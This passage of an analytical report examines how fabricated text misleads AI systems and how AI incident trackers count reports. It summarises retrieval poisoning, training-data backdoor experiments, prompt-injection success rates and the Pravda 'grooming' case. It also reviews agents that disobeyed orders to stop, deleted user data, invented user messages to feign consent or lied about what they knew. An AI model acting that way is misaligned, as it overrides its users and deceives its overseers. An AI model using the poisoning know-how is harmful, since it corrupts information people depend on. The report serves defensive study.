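A peer-reviewed journal then published a paper that cited the work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made the disease look better established to the chatbots. The journal later retracted the paper, and the preprint server removed both preprints in April 2026, about two years after chatbots began repeating the claim. For a time, anyone counting sources would have found a preprint, a journal and several chatbots in agreement, although the claim came from one team's joke. An outbreak report could gain false support in the same way by passing between BEACON and EIOS.

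The published accounts do not give the number of questions the team asked or the share of answers that mentioned the disease, so they show that this can happen but not how often. They also do not establish how the chatbots found the disease. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. But the chatbots named the disease within a few months of the first posts, and training and releasing a model usually takes longer, so at least some of them probably found the pages through a live web search.

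### The hot dog champion

In February 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tested a tip that a single article on a person's own website could change what chatbots tell other people. He wrote a post on his low-traffic personal site about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, and cited a contest in South Dakota. He describes the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The OECD incident monitor entry *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI summaries in Google's search results repeated the invented facts as true.

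Hardly anyone else had written about hot-dog-eating journalists or bixonimania, so a search turned up little to contradict the fakes. Similarly, an AI system that looks for more information on the first report of an outbreak in a small town will usually find only the report itself and perhaps some copies of it, whether or not the outbreak is real.

### Measuring the effect of one planted page

Many AI systems answer a question by searching a collection, such as the web or an agency's archive, for related passages and adding them to the input of a model, which writes its answer from them. An attacker who plants a page in the collection needs the software to retrieve it and the model to adopt its claim. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports that, in one set of tests, planting three documents per question put false text in the top ten results 94% of the time and produced the attacker's answer 69%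 of the time.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested AI research agents, which plan a series of searches and then write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it, in the style of scientific papers, news stories, blogs or social media posts. They counted the reports that endorsed the false conclusion, leaving out those that only mentioned or refuted it. No report endorsed it without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% did with one.

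Adding more planted documents or ranking them higher in the search results made little difference. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the planted documents came first and in 64.5% when they came last. Timing mattered more. The rate was 40.5% when the document was there from the start, 44.2% when it arrived during the research, and much higher when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report. A hoaxer may not need the dozens of accounts and cloned news sites that the Louisiana hoaxers used to mislead such an agent.

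### Filters, warnings and detectors

*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compares defences for retrieval systems. Dahal and Xiong planted false passages in two standard collections of factual questions. They took 100 questions from each collection and had Llama-3-8B, a small 2024 model, answer each question from the five passages the software retrieved. The table gives the number of answers that endorsed the attacker's false claim with one planted passage.

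| Defence | HotpotQA questions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 42 |
| Instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence | 61 | 55 |
| TrustRAG, which filters passages and resolves conflicts between them | 11 | 7 |

Filtering cut the false answers by two-thirds or more. Telling the model to be careful increased them, and Dahal and Xiong do not establish why. Zhu and colleagues reduced false conclusions with a more specific instruction, which told agents to confirm important claims with primary or independent sources and to leave out weak ones. The results may differ because these agents could search for more evidence, while Dahal and Xiong's model had only the passages it was given. Neither the specific instruction nor a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim eliminated the false conclusions.

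How well a defence appears to work also depends on how researchers score it. A simple test counts an answer as a failure whenever it contains the attacker's claim. By that test, TrustRAG had no net effect on the HotpotQA questions, because it removed the claim from 20 answers and added it to 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 answers and found that in 14 of the 20 new cases, the model had mentioned the claim to question or reject it. The filter had actually prevented 16 false answers and caused six.

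Detectors that look for suspicious patterns in retrieval scores did well against a single planted passage. One of them intercepted 59 of 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. It intercepted none when Dahal and Xiong planted five passages, as many as the model read. Such a detector presumably needs genuine passages for comparison, and there may be none about an invented outbreak.

### How few documents can plant a behaviour

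Fabricated text can influence a model more slowly through training. Developers train language models on vast amounts of web text, and researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to control some fixed percentage of it to influence the model, which would be impractical for the largest models.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to test whether larger models take more documents to poison. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would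 write normally until someone used the trigger, and then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones needed.

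The result has limits that matter for surveillance. The experiment made models produce gibberish, which is easier to cause and to notice than a false belief about an outbreak. The effect faded somewhat when the researchers continued training on clean text, and they did not test whether it would survive the full process that turns a raw model into a product. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers took part, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours. Attackers would also have to get their documents into the training data, which the researchers assumed they could do.

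### From a web comment to a model's opinion

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text in website comments would reach a training collection. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. The researchers then simulated planting false comments, without posting any on real websites. Of these, 71.9% survived the software that extracts text from web pages, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the quality filters of a well-known open collection. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to comment on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which is feasible with automation. Websites that block automated comments would lower the estimate.

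They then trained models on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Pfizer over Moderna, and measured how often each model preferred that rival. A score of 50% would mean no preference.

| Model | No planted text | 0.001% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, raw | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% |
| The same after instruction training | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion parameters, raw | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% |
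| The same after instruction training | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

The larger model was trained on 20 times as much text, so the 0.001% that was planted came to about 520,000 tokens, compared with 26,000 for the smaller model. That may be why the same percentage shifted it further, and it fits the finding that the absolute amount of planted text matters. But ordinary instruction training, with no planted text, removed most of the effect in the larger model. This is encouraging for agencies that use finished commercial models, although even the larger model is tiny by current standards.

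Existing filters offer less protection than their 5.5% pass rate suggests. They also discard nearly all pages with genuine comments, letting through only 7.2%, so they barely distinguish planted text from the rest. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. They suggest treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing a page with earlier copies to find late additions. They did not measure how well these methods would work.

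*Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that replacing as little as 0.001% of the medical text in a model's training data with misinformation made its answers measurably more harmful, and that standard tests failed to detect the change.

### When the false number fades but the story remains

An agency that trains a model further on its own news collection may be more exposed to false stories than one that buys a finished model, because each false story is a larger share of a smaller collection. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied such a case in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, using posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts blamed arsonists and claimed more than 180 arson arrests in New South Wales. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for various reasons and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

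Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a model on the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text, then asked each copy to write summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The claim that police had arrested people for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, compared with three after the corrected posts and one after the neutral text. It was most common in public briefings, appearing in seven of nine. The answers often included the arson story without the inflated number, so a checker looking only for the number would have missed it. The false posts made up 1.76% of the added training text, a far larger share than an outsider could plausibly contribute to a general model's training.

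A second experiment by Tian and Rizoiu suggests that quizzing a model on facts is not enough to test it. They trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, then used the models' yes-or-no answers to choose a capital from eight cards. When asked directly, the models nearly always preferred the false capital, but false training raised the share of false cards chosen by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Conversely, in one small model, 26 of the 63 choices that changed from right to wrong were for countries whose true capital the model still preferred when asked directly. An agency that suspects its model has learned something false should therefore also check the model's briefings and ratings.

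### Did the Pravda network groom chatbots?

The best-known possible case of training-data poisoning outside research experiments is Pravda, a network of websites that republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024. The network had about 150 sites and published 3.6 million articles that year, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Few people seem to read the sites, and The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that the network was aimed at machines and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

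In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated them in 33% of answers, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 968*.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that chatbots repeated false claims much less often than NewsGuard had reported. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from each of two countries, for 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used it to support disinformation. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for wording them to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation along with answers that repeated it.

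All 34 citations came from questions about obscure details that few other outlets had covered, and none from the three questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots ran into data voids, topics with so little reliable information that a search turns up whatever exists. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda should have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

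This is good evidence that the network had not changed how the chatbots generally describe the war in Ukraine. It is weaker evidence against deliberate seeding, because any detailed invented story creates a data void: reliable outlets have not covered the event, and debunkers take time to notice the story. A network that published thousands of such stories to catch chatbots would produce the same pattern as one that did so for other reasons. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people may create some voids artificially, and Lawfare argues that both accidental exposure and deliberate seeding occur.

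For a monitoring desk, the dispute about motive matters less than how the text reached the answer. The citations suggest that the chatbots found the Pravda pages by searching, and if so, the desk can block the sites today. If the claims came from training data, the developer has to fix the problem. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European model whose training data excluded the network and other domains under EU sanctions. But blocking domains does not remove claims that others have repeated. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network on Wikipedia, which most sensible source lists would include.

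### Instructions inside a document

Prompt injection uses planted text to give the model an order instead of a false fact. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the document it has to read as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give priority to the operator, but nothing firmly separates instructions from the document, so the model may follow a sentence in an article that looks like a command. The sentence can also be invisible to people, because software that extracts text from a page may pick up words that a browser does not display.

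An injected instruction could make an AI rate a report of an invented outbreak as reliable. It could also make the AI leave a true report out of a summary, which is harder to notice because the analyst sees nothing to check. If the AI can send messages or change files, the instruction might trigger those actions.

Developers have made these attacks less successful but have not stopped them. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025), Anthropic reported that attacks on an AI agent operating a web browser succeeded in tests 23.6% of the time without added safeguards and 11.2% with them. Later models may do better, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an 11.2% chance and the attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed about 70% of the time. If each had a 1% chance, at least one of ten would still succeed about 10% of the time.

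Published results for defences tend to be too optimistic, because researchers often test a defence against a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences with methods adapted to each one. In the original tests, attackers' success rates were near zero against most of these defences, but the adapted attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The figures cover general AI systems and several kinds of attack, so they are only a rough guide for a disease surveillance desk. The desk is safer assuming that some injected instructions will work and limiting the damage they can do.

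### What a restricted source list costs

The simplest protection is to let the AI read only approved outlets. Such a list would have kept out the hot dog post, which appeared on one man's little-read website. It might not have kept out bixonimania, because a health desk has good reason to approve preprint servers and peer-reviewed journals, and the invented disease appeared in both.

Approving a website as a source can also let in text that strangers post there. Comments below a local newspaper's articles, for example, may reach the model along with the journalist's text. Desks should therefore remove comments before the AI reads a page, even on sites they trust.

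Monitoring only listed sources misses reports that appear elsewhere. In the Robert Koch Institute's comparison, using the short list instead of the long one missed one signal in 20 and typically delayed detection by half a day. The true loss is probably higher, because the comparison couldn't count reports that never reached the team, such as an illness in a village mentioned only on a local radio station's page.

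Relying on a list of trusted sources probably delays outbreak detection most in places with few established outlets, where clinics are also often weak and informal reports matter most. A surveillance desk can estimate its own delay by finding the first public mention of each outbreak confirmed in the past year and checking whether that source was on its list at the time. If it wasn't, the delay is the time between that mention and the first report from a listed source.

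A list of approved sources does less harm if it is used to decide how to handle a report instead of whether anyone sees it. The AI could summarise reports from approved sources and pass those from unknown ones to a person in their original words, marked as unconfirmed. This takes staff time, and the queue of unconfirmed reports would need the same protection against flooding as any other channel open to unknown senders.

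### Showing the passage behind each claim

A system can display the exact sentence from which the AI took each fact, with a link to the page. An analyst can then spot errors the model introduced within seconds, such as a draft that gives 59 contagious patients when the source sentence gives two. The link would also have helped with bixonimania, since anyone who opened the paper's methods section would have learned that the condition was made up, but the scientists who cited the paper evidently did not look there.

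The same display would not have exposed the hot dog post, because the post did contain the claim. A source shows where a statement came from, but the analyst still has to check whether it is true. A link can also make a weak claim look better supported. According to Alyukov and colleagues, about a third of the chatbot answers that mentioned Pravda without supporting its claims presented its sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

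A planted passage can mislead a model without stating the false conclusion. Dahal and Xiong built attacks in which the model reached the attacker's answer only by combining a planted passage with a genuine one. In disease surveillance, for example, a genuine report might describe deaths in one town while a false page states that the town's name is another name for a different place. The summary would then need to cite every passage behind each claim, and the analyst would have to check them all, including the seemingly minor one about place names.

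### Keeping the reading model away from actions

A model that reads unknown documents should not be able to send alerts, edit the source list, delete items or publish. It can fill in a fixed form for each document, with the disease, place, date, number of cases and supporting sentence. Ordinary software then checks the format of the entries and passes them to an analyst. If someone plants an instruction to send an email in a document, it has no effect, because the model cannot send email and the form has no field for it.

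Reading each document separately limits the damage further. If a model reads 50 articles together and writes a summary, an instruction in one of them can change how the model treats the other 49. If it reads them one at a time, the instruction can corrupt only the form for its own article. But the model then can't connect information across articles, so a later step has to combine the forms. That step should receive only short structured fields, since a free-text field could pass an instruction along.

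This separation does not depend on recognising an attack, so it should hold up better than a filter when attackers change their wording. It does not protect against poisoned training data or false content, because a form that accurately records an invented outbreak is still wrong. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that earlier poisoning studies tested what chatbots wrote, not what agents did. There is therefore less evidence about poisoned models that can act, which is another reason not to let the reading model act.

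### Using several models

A desk could have several models read each report and accept only what they agree on. This helps with random mistakes, such as a misread case count. It helps less with fabricated text, because the same false page can mislead every model, just as several newspapers can repeat an error by copying the same story. However many models agree, the chance that the page was fabricated limits how much their agreement can raise the odds that the event is real.

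The method that Dahal and Xiong call KeywordAgg pools evidence from several passages instead of trusting any one of them. On the Natural Questions set, it reduced false answers from 42 to 20 with one planted passage. With five, it endorsed the attacker's claim in 57% of the cases where the scoring was clear. Pooling works when most of the evidence is genuine, so it can fail when a hoaxer plants enough pages.

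Models seem more useful as checkers with a narrow question. Zhu and colleagues kept a planted document only if five models with web search all judged it misleading. The five included the models behind the open-source agents that later adopted the documents' conclusions, so a model that rejected a claim when asked to verify it could still accept the claim during a long task. A desk can therefore ask a separate model "Does anything outside this document confirm the event?" before the drafting model sees the document. The result does not show how many fakes such a check would catch, because Zhu and colleagues discarded or rewrote every document that any of the five accepted.

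The checking model also needs evidence that the attacker did not supply. In the same study, the agent that rechecked finished reports searched a collection that still contained the planted documents, which may be one reason it did not remove all the false conclusions. Calling a hospital at a number listed in an existing directory is a better check than searching again.

### Planting known fakes as a running test

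A one-off trial with planted reports shows how good a desk's defences are at the start. Planting a few every week would also show when the defences get worse, for example after a developer updates the model.

Suppose the desk plants five fakes a week and the system normally lets 5% through. If a fault raises that to 50%, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the next week's fakes will get through. A rise from 5% to 10% is much harder to see, because it means 26 failures a year instead of 13. Small weekly tests are therefore better at detecting sudden failures than gradual ones.

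Dahal and Xiong's reading of the 40 answers showed that the score should distinguish a system that repeats a fake as true from one that mentions it with a warning. The fakes should also be of different kinds, since a system may catch a false death toll and still follow a hidden instruction. They will be easier to catch than a determined attacker's unless someone on staff spends time trying to beat the current defences.

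Fake documents made for a test can spread beyond it, as bixonimania did. Zhu and colleagues avoided this by adding their false documents only to a closed copy of the search results. A desk could likewise add its fakes only to a closed copy of its feed, and keep a list of them so that staff can remove any that end up in a draft.

A system that rejected every report from an unknown source would pass a test made up only of fakes. The desk therefore also needs to include genuine first reports from obscure sources, in their original vague wording. These reports have to be recent, because the model's training data may include how older outbreaks turned out.

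## Tracking AI incidents from public reports

People also fabricate reports about AI systems. An edited screenshot can make a chatbot appear to have deceived its user. Investigators cannot visit the scene as an epidemiologist would visit a village, and often the only evidence is a text record on somebody's computer.

Three trackers collect reports of AI incidents from public sources. Editors build the AI Incident Database mostly from published news. The OECD uses language models to sort news stories for its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, searches posts on X for evidence that AI systems have acted against their users' wishes.

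### The AI Incident Database

Anyone can submit a published report through the AI Incident Database's website. An editor then decides whether it describes a new incident, which gets its own number, or belongs with one already listed. Editors also look for incidents themselves. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, numbered 1471 to 1618. By 21 September, the database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page listed Incident 1697.

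Incidents are numbered in the order editors added them, sometimes long after they happened. One of the 148 is an alleged wrongful arrest from June 2021. At least 15 come from Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of AI-made videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs, because they partly reflect what editors were researching.

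Editors generally rely on what journalists, courts and companies have published, and do not have the AI system's logs. Most entry titles therefore contain a word such as "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly". This records an unconfirmed claim honestly, but anyone who only counts the entries misses the warning. Editors can correct an entry later, and Atherton notes that they may revise titles as they review older records.

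A fake can also be an AI incident. The Tehran Times' altered picture of a radar is Incident 1494. In Incident 1479, someone used a ChatGPT image of a nonexistent homeless man in false reports of burglary and sexual battery to the police in Florida. A disease network should discard a fabricated report, but in this database the fabrication may be the incident itself, so the editor has to find out whether someone made it with AI. A picture forged with ordinary photo-editing software is not an AI incident.

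### The OECD monitor

The OECD's process is almost entirely automatic, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It starts with Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI, and they go through five steps:

1. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem unrelated to AI harm.
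2. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (it plausibly could have) and unrelated events.
3. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and details such as severity from three articles by different outlets.
5. Software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

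About ten events a day become entries, although another part of the same page gives an average of 30. The OECD warns that it does not independently verify the information.

Taking the most common label across articles protects against a model misreading one of them, but not against a false story, because three outlets that copied the same news agency count as three votes.

Corrections are a bigger weakness. The monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD says later ones are likely to become a separate event. The model writes the summary when it creates the entry, so a retraction published a week later would probably leave the original summary unchanged and might produce a second entry. The OECD describes no step for withdrawing an entry that proves false.

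In August 2026, newspapers reported that the Loss of Control Observatory had counted more than 300 incidents in July. The OECD's models logged this news as a single incident, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The entry's explanation, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, mentions "injury to persons via cyberattacks". But Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported that the Observatory had stressed that most of its incidents caused no significant harm.

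A collection of unconfirmed posts thus became a news story about a number, and then an entry in a second tracker that listed a more serious harm. Someone who consulted both trackers could mistake the second for confirmation of the first.

### How the Observatory gets from three million posts to 698 incidents

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe the Observatory's method and first results. They looked for scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers did not intend. They also counted related behaviour, such as disobeying an instruction or lying about having finished a task. They argue that news-based databases miss most of these incidents because journalists prefer dramatic stories with measurable harm, and that entries can take weeks or months to appear.

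Users often post a screenshot or a link to the conversation as evidence. The study covers posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

| Stage | What happened | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Software searched for posts that mentioned AI, used a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and contained an image or a link to a conversation | 3,391,950 posts |
| First screening | A cheap language model removed clearly unrelated posts and kept doubtful ones | 183,420 posts |
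| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model from Anthropic, scored each post from 0 to 9, and posts with at least 5 went through | 895 posts |
| Merging | Software and a final review combined posts about the same incident | 698 incidents |

The order resembles WHO's for disease reports, except that a language model made the stricter selection instead of trained epidemiologists.

A score of 5 meant that the post contained clear evidence and that an innocent explanation was less likely than scheming or something like it. The post could still have partial evidence, describe something minor or raise "some credibility concerns". Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. Raising the threshold by one point would have cut the total to 182.

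The incident that scored 8 is also one of the best documented. An AI agent offered code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later published its instructions, which did not call for such a post. The owner had a reason to present innocent instructions, but the blog post was public and Shambaugh had no part in writing it.

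Merging mattered because one story can produce many posts. The study found 112 posts about an agent that deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, after she told it to stop. The AI Incident Database lists the event as Incident 1542, dated 23 February 2026, but added it only in the batch that began in May, which supports the complaint that such databases are slow.

The software first grouped posts with similar wording, then joined groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. Every group of three or more posts got a final review. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call this review manual, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.

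The review counted five posts about Replit, an AI coding tool, as five separate incidents. The researchers themselves described one as a later report of a database deletion that another post had already covered, one as a follow-up about a wiped codebase, and one as a round-up of several agents' mistakes. The deletion also appears to be the one that *Fortune* reported in July 2025, before the study period began. A few such errors hardly change the total of 698, but they show that a counted incident may be an old story posted again.

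### Four kinds of inauthentic report

Shaffer Shane and colleagues name four ways in which a post could mislead them, and they gave the scoring model instructions against each.

| Kind of report | Measure against it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A fake transcript, such as a doctored screenshot | Reject adverts, scams, memes and jokes, and judge whether the evidence is plausible | A sober fake that reads like an ordinary complaint |
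| A false or exaggerated account of what happened | Lower the score if the context is unclear or another explanation is as likely, and choose the lower score when in doubt | A user who leaves out their own part in it |
| An ordinary error that looks like scheming | Assume an error when in doubt | An error that happens to look deliberate |
| An experiment presented as normal use | Label experiments, so that the count can exclude them | A test that the poster does not mention |

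These measures probably remove most of the jokes and misunderstandings, which are likely the bulk of the problem. They do much less against a deliberate forger, because all four are instructions to one model reading one post, and the forger wrote everything in that post. The researchers also published the full scoring prompt, which is good scientific practice but lets a forger see exactly what earns a high score.

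The model did not always follow its instructions. It was supposed to give a score of 0 to any post without a transcript, yet the published examples include such a post, about an agent that reportedly released malicious software packages. The post's evidence was an email exchange with a security expert, which the researchers thought was authentic.

The researchers acknowledge that some inauthentic reports may remain in their data. They compare the data with the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Nobody can vouch for every card, but the overall pattern is still useful. The comparison holds for honest mistakes but is weaker for fakes, because patients gain no audience by filling in a card, while a startling post about an AI can bring its author many followers.

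Some of the most striking incidents are hard to check from a screenshot. The Observatory's August 2026 report describes agents that inserted invented user messages to simulate consent, according to *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. One agent copied its user's writing style to invent an order to delete a folder of source code. In a screenshot, an invented message may look the same as one the user typed, so a careless user who did order the deletion could blame the agent. To find out who wrote the message, a checker would need the log kept by the agent's software or by the company that runs the model.

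### What agreement on 52 posts shows

To choose a scoring model, the researchers selected 52 posts, some with signs of scheming and some without. Two experts scored each post, and nine language models scored the same posts three times. The researchers measured agreement with a form of Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement) that counts large differences more heavily than small ones. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' combined score, at 0.77.

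The model did about as well as a third expert would have, so this result does not make it a better judge than the two experts. The average of two people's scores is steadier than either person's, so it is easier to agree with. If the two experts' errors were similar in size and unrelated, a third expert of the same quality should reach about 0.76 against their average.

The experts also had only the post and its pictures. If they and the model both rated a fake as genuine, the test recorded perfect agreement. Testing accuracy would require posts known to be real or fake, such as a mix of researcher-made fakes and real cases with complete logs. Claude Opus 4.6 also gave the most consistent scores when it reread the same post, but consistent scores can still be wrong.

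Many of the posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored are about Claude. The researchers do not report whether it scored these differently from posts about its competitors, which would be easy to test with another company's model.

### What a shared link leaves out

Shaffer Shane and colleagues regard shared links as the most reliable evidence. Companies such as OpenAI let users publish a conversation at a link on the company's own website. The researchers write that these links "cannot be doctored or faked".

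That is fair for the visible text, because the user cannot edit the page. But the page may not show everything that shaped the answers. ChatGPT lets users save custom instructions that apply to all their conversations, and OpenAI has told users that these stay private when they share a link. Someone could save an instruction telling ChatGPT to confess to a secret plan whenever a user asks about the weather, then ask about the weather and share the conversation. Readers would see a genuine ChatGPT response that looked like an unprompted confession.

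Models can also draw on details from earlier chats. In one incident in the study, Gemini used a fact it had stored about the user's past work, then made up another explanation for how it knew. A link to that conversation alone would not show where the fact came from.

The links may also have had little effect on the scores. The researchers describe sending the model each post's text and images but mention no step in which it opened a link. Many of the incidents involved coding agents that run on the user's own computer, and the only record of such an incident that reaches X is often a screenshot.

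AI companies could fix much of this by letting users export a conversation with every hidden instruction included, in a file the company signs the way some cameras sign photographs. Users could still withhold their instructions, but readers would know that something was missing.

### How many false posts would explain the rise

The study's main finding is that incidents rose nearly fivefold between the first month and the last.

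| | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 9 February to 12 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 |
| Accepted incidents | 65 | 319 |
| Accepted incidents per 1,000 screened posts | 2.1 | 6.0 |

At the first month's rate, the last month would have produced about 111 incidents, roughly 207 fewer than it did. The difference is 3.9 for every 1,000 posts screened. If the model wrongly accepted about four more posts per 1,000 in the last month than in the first, the share of posts describing real incidents may not have risen.

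The 52-post test was too small to show that the error rate was below four per 1,000. Even if the model had wrongly accepted none of 52 unsuitable posts, the true rate could still have been nearly 60 per 1,000. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, the researchers would have needed the model to make no mistakes on about 750 unsuitable posts.

A constant error rate would not explain the rise, because the number of wrongly accepted posts would then have grown only 1.7-fold, the same as the number of posts screened. The model's error rate would have had to increase, which could happen if forgers improved or if people learned which stories attract attention.

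The other reply is that four in 1,000 sounds small only because few posts were accepted. The 207 extra incidents are 65% of the last month's total, so false posts could explain all the extra incidents only if about two-thirds of that month's incidents were false. A forger could produce that many with six or seven posts a day, each about a different event so that the software did not merge them, but the study contains no evidence of such a campaign.

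The researchers could settle the matter by picking 30 of the 319 incidents at random, contacting the people who posted them, and asking for the complete logs. If false posts explained the rise, about 20 of the 30 would fail this check. Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked into the background of some incidents and mention contacting posters as a further safeguard for some uses of the data, but they report no such sample.

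They defend the trend with statistics. Incidents grew much faster than posts that passed the first screening, and faster than negative posts about AI in general, which rose 1.3 times. The trend remained after they adjusted for both. These tests make chance and general chatter poor explanations, but they provide little evidence that the reports are authentic, because fakes that imitate a fashionable kind of story would also grow faster than general chatter.

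The researchers do not claim that models became more inclined to scheme. They list other possible causes, including wider use of agents and more attention to the subject, and note that several popular agent products came out during the study. Wider use of agents probably explains much of the increase, since an agent that can delete files can cause more problems for users to report than a chatbot can. The researchers cannot calculate a rate per use because nobody outside the companies knows how many conversations took place.

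Later counts are less steady than the fivefold rise suggests. IT之家 gives 158 incidents for June 2026, 306 for July, and 1,664 for the year up to 9 August. The July figure is 9.9 a day, close to the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study, so much of the reported doubling was a recovery from a low June. In the 30 days to 7 August the Observatory counted 11.3 a day, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March, so The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) correctly reports a record.

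These figures also leave out real incidents, possibly far more than any false reports they include. Eastern Eye notes that most of the 2026 cases came from software developers, and that a user has to notice an incident, recognise that it matters and post it on X before the Observatory can count it.

### Three stories that were not what they seemed

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone, assigned to destroy missile sites, killed its operator because the operator kept calling off attacks. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which organised the conference, published a summary, and news outlets around the world repeated it.

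An Air Force spokeswoman denied that any such simulation had taken place. Her denial proved little on its own, but Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. All the news stories depended on his talk, so his retraction left them without support. He still thought the outcome was plausible, and the retraction did not rule it out.

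People posed as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 and was meant for agents to post on and people only to watch. Screenshots soon spread in which agents seemed to be founding a religion or planning to talk where no human could read them. The security company Wiz found that the site had no way to check whether a poster was an AI, and that about 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million registered agents. *MIT Technology Review* reported that one of the most widely shared posts, a call for private spaces for agents, was written by a person pretending to be an agent. Many other posts came from agents, but their owners could have told them what to write.

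The Observatory's search terms include "moltbook", so it would have collected such screenshots. Its scoring instructions warn the model about long role-play on consciousness or "breaking free", which should have removed the most theatrical ones. A less dramatic fake, such as one in which an agent complained about its owner's passwords, would have been harder to reject.

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, the first known ransomware to use a language model. (Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) About a week later, researchers at New York University said they had written it as an experiment and uploaded it to a public service that scans files for malicious code. The program was real, but no criminal had used it. ESET had warned that it might be a demonstration or unfinished work, but many headlines left that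 out. A monitor with the OECD's four-day window would probably have filed the researchers' explanation separately from the original story.

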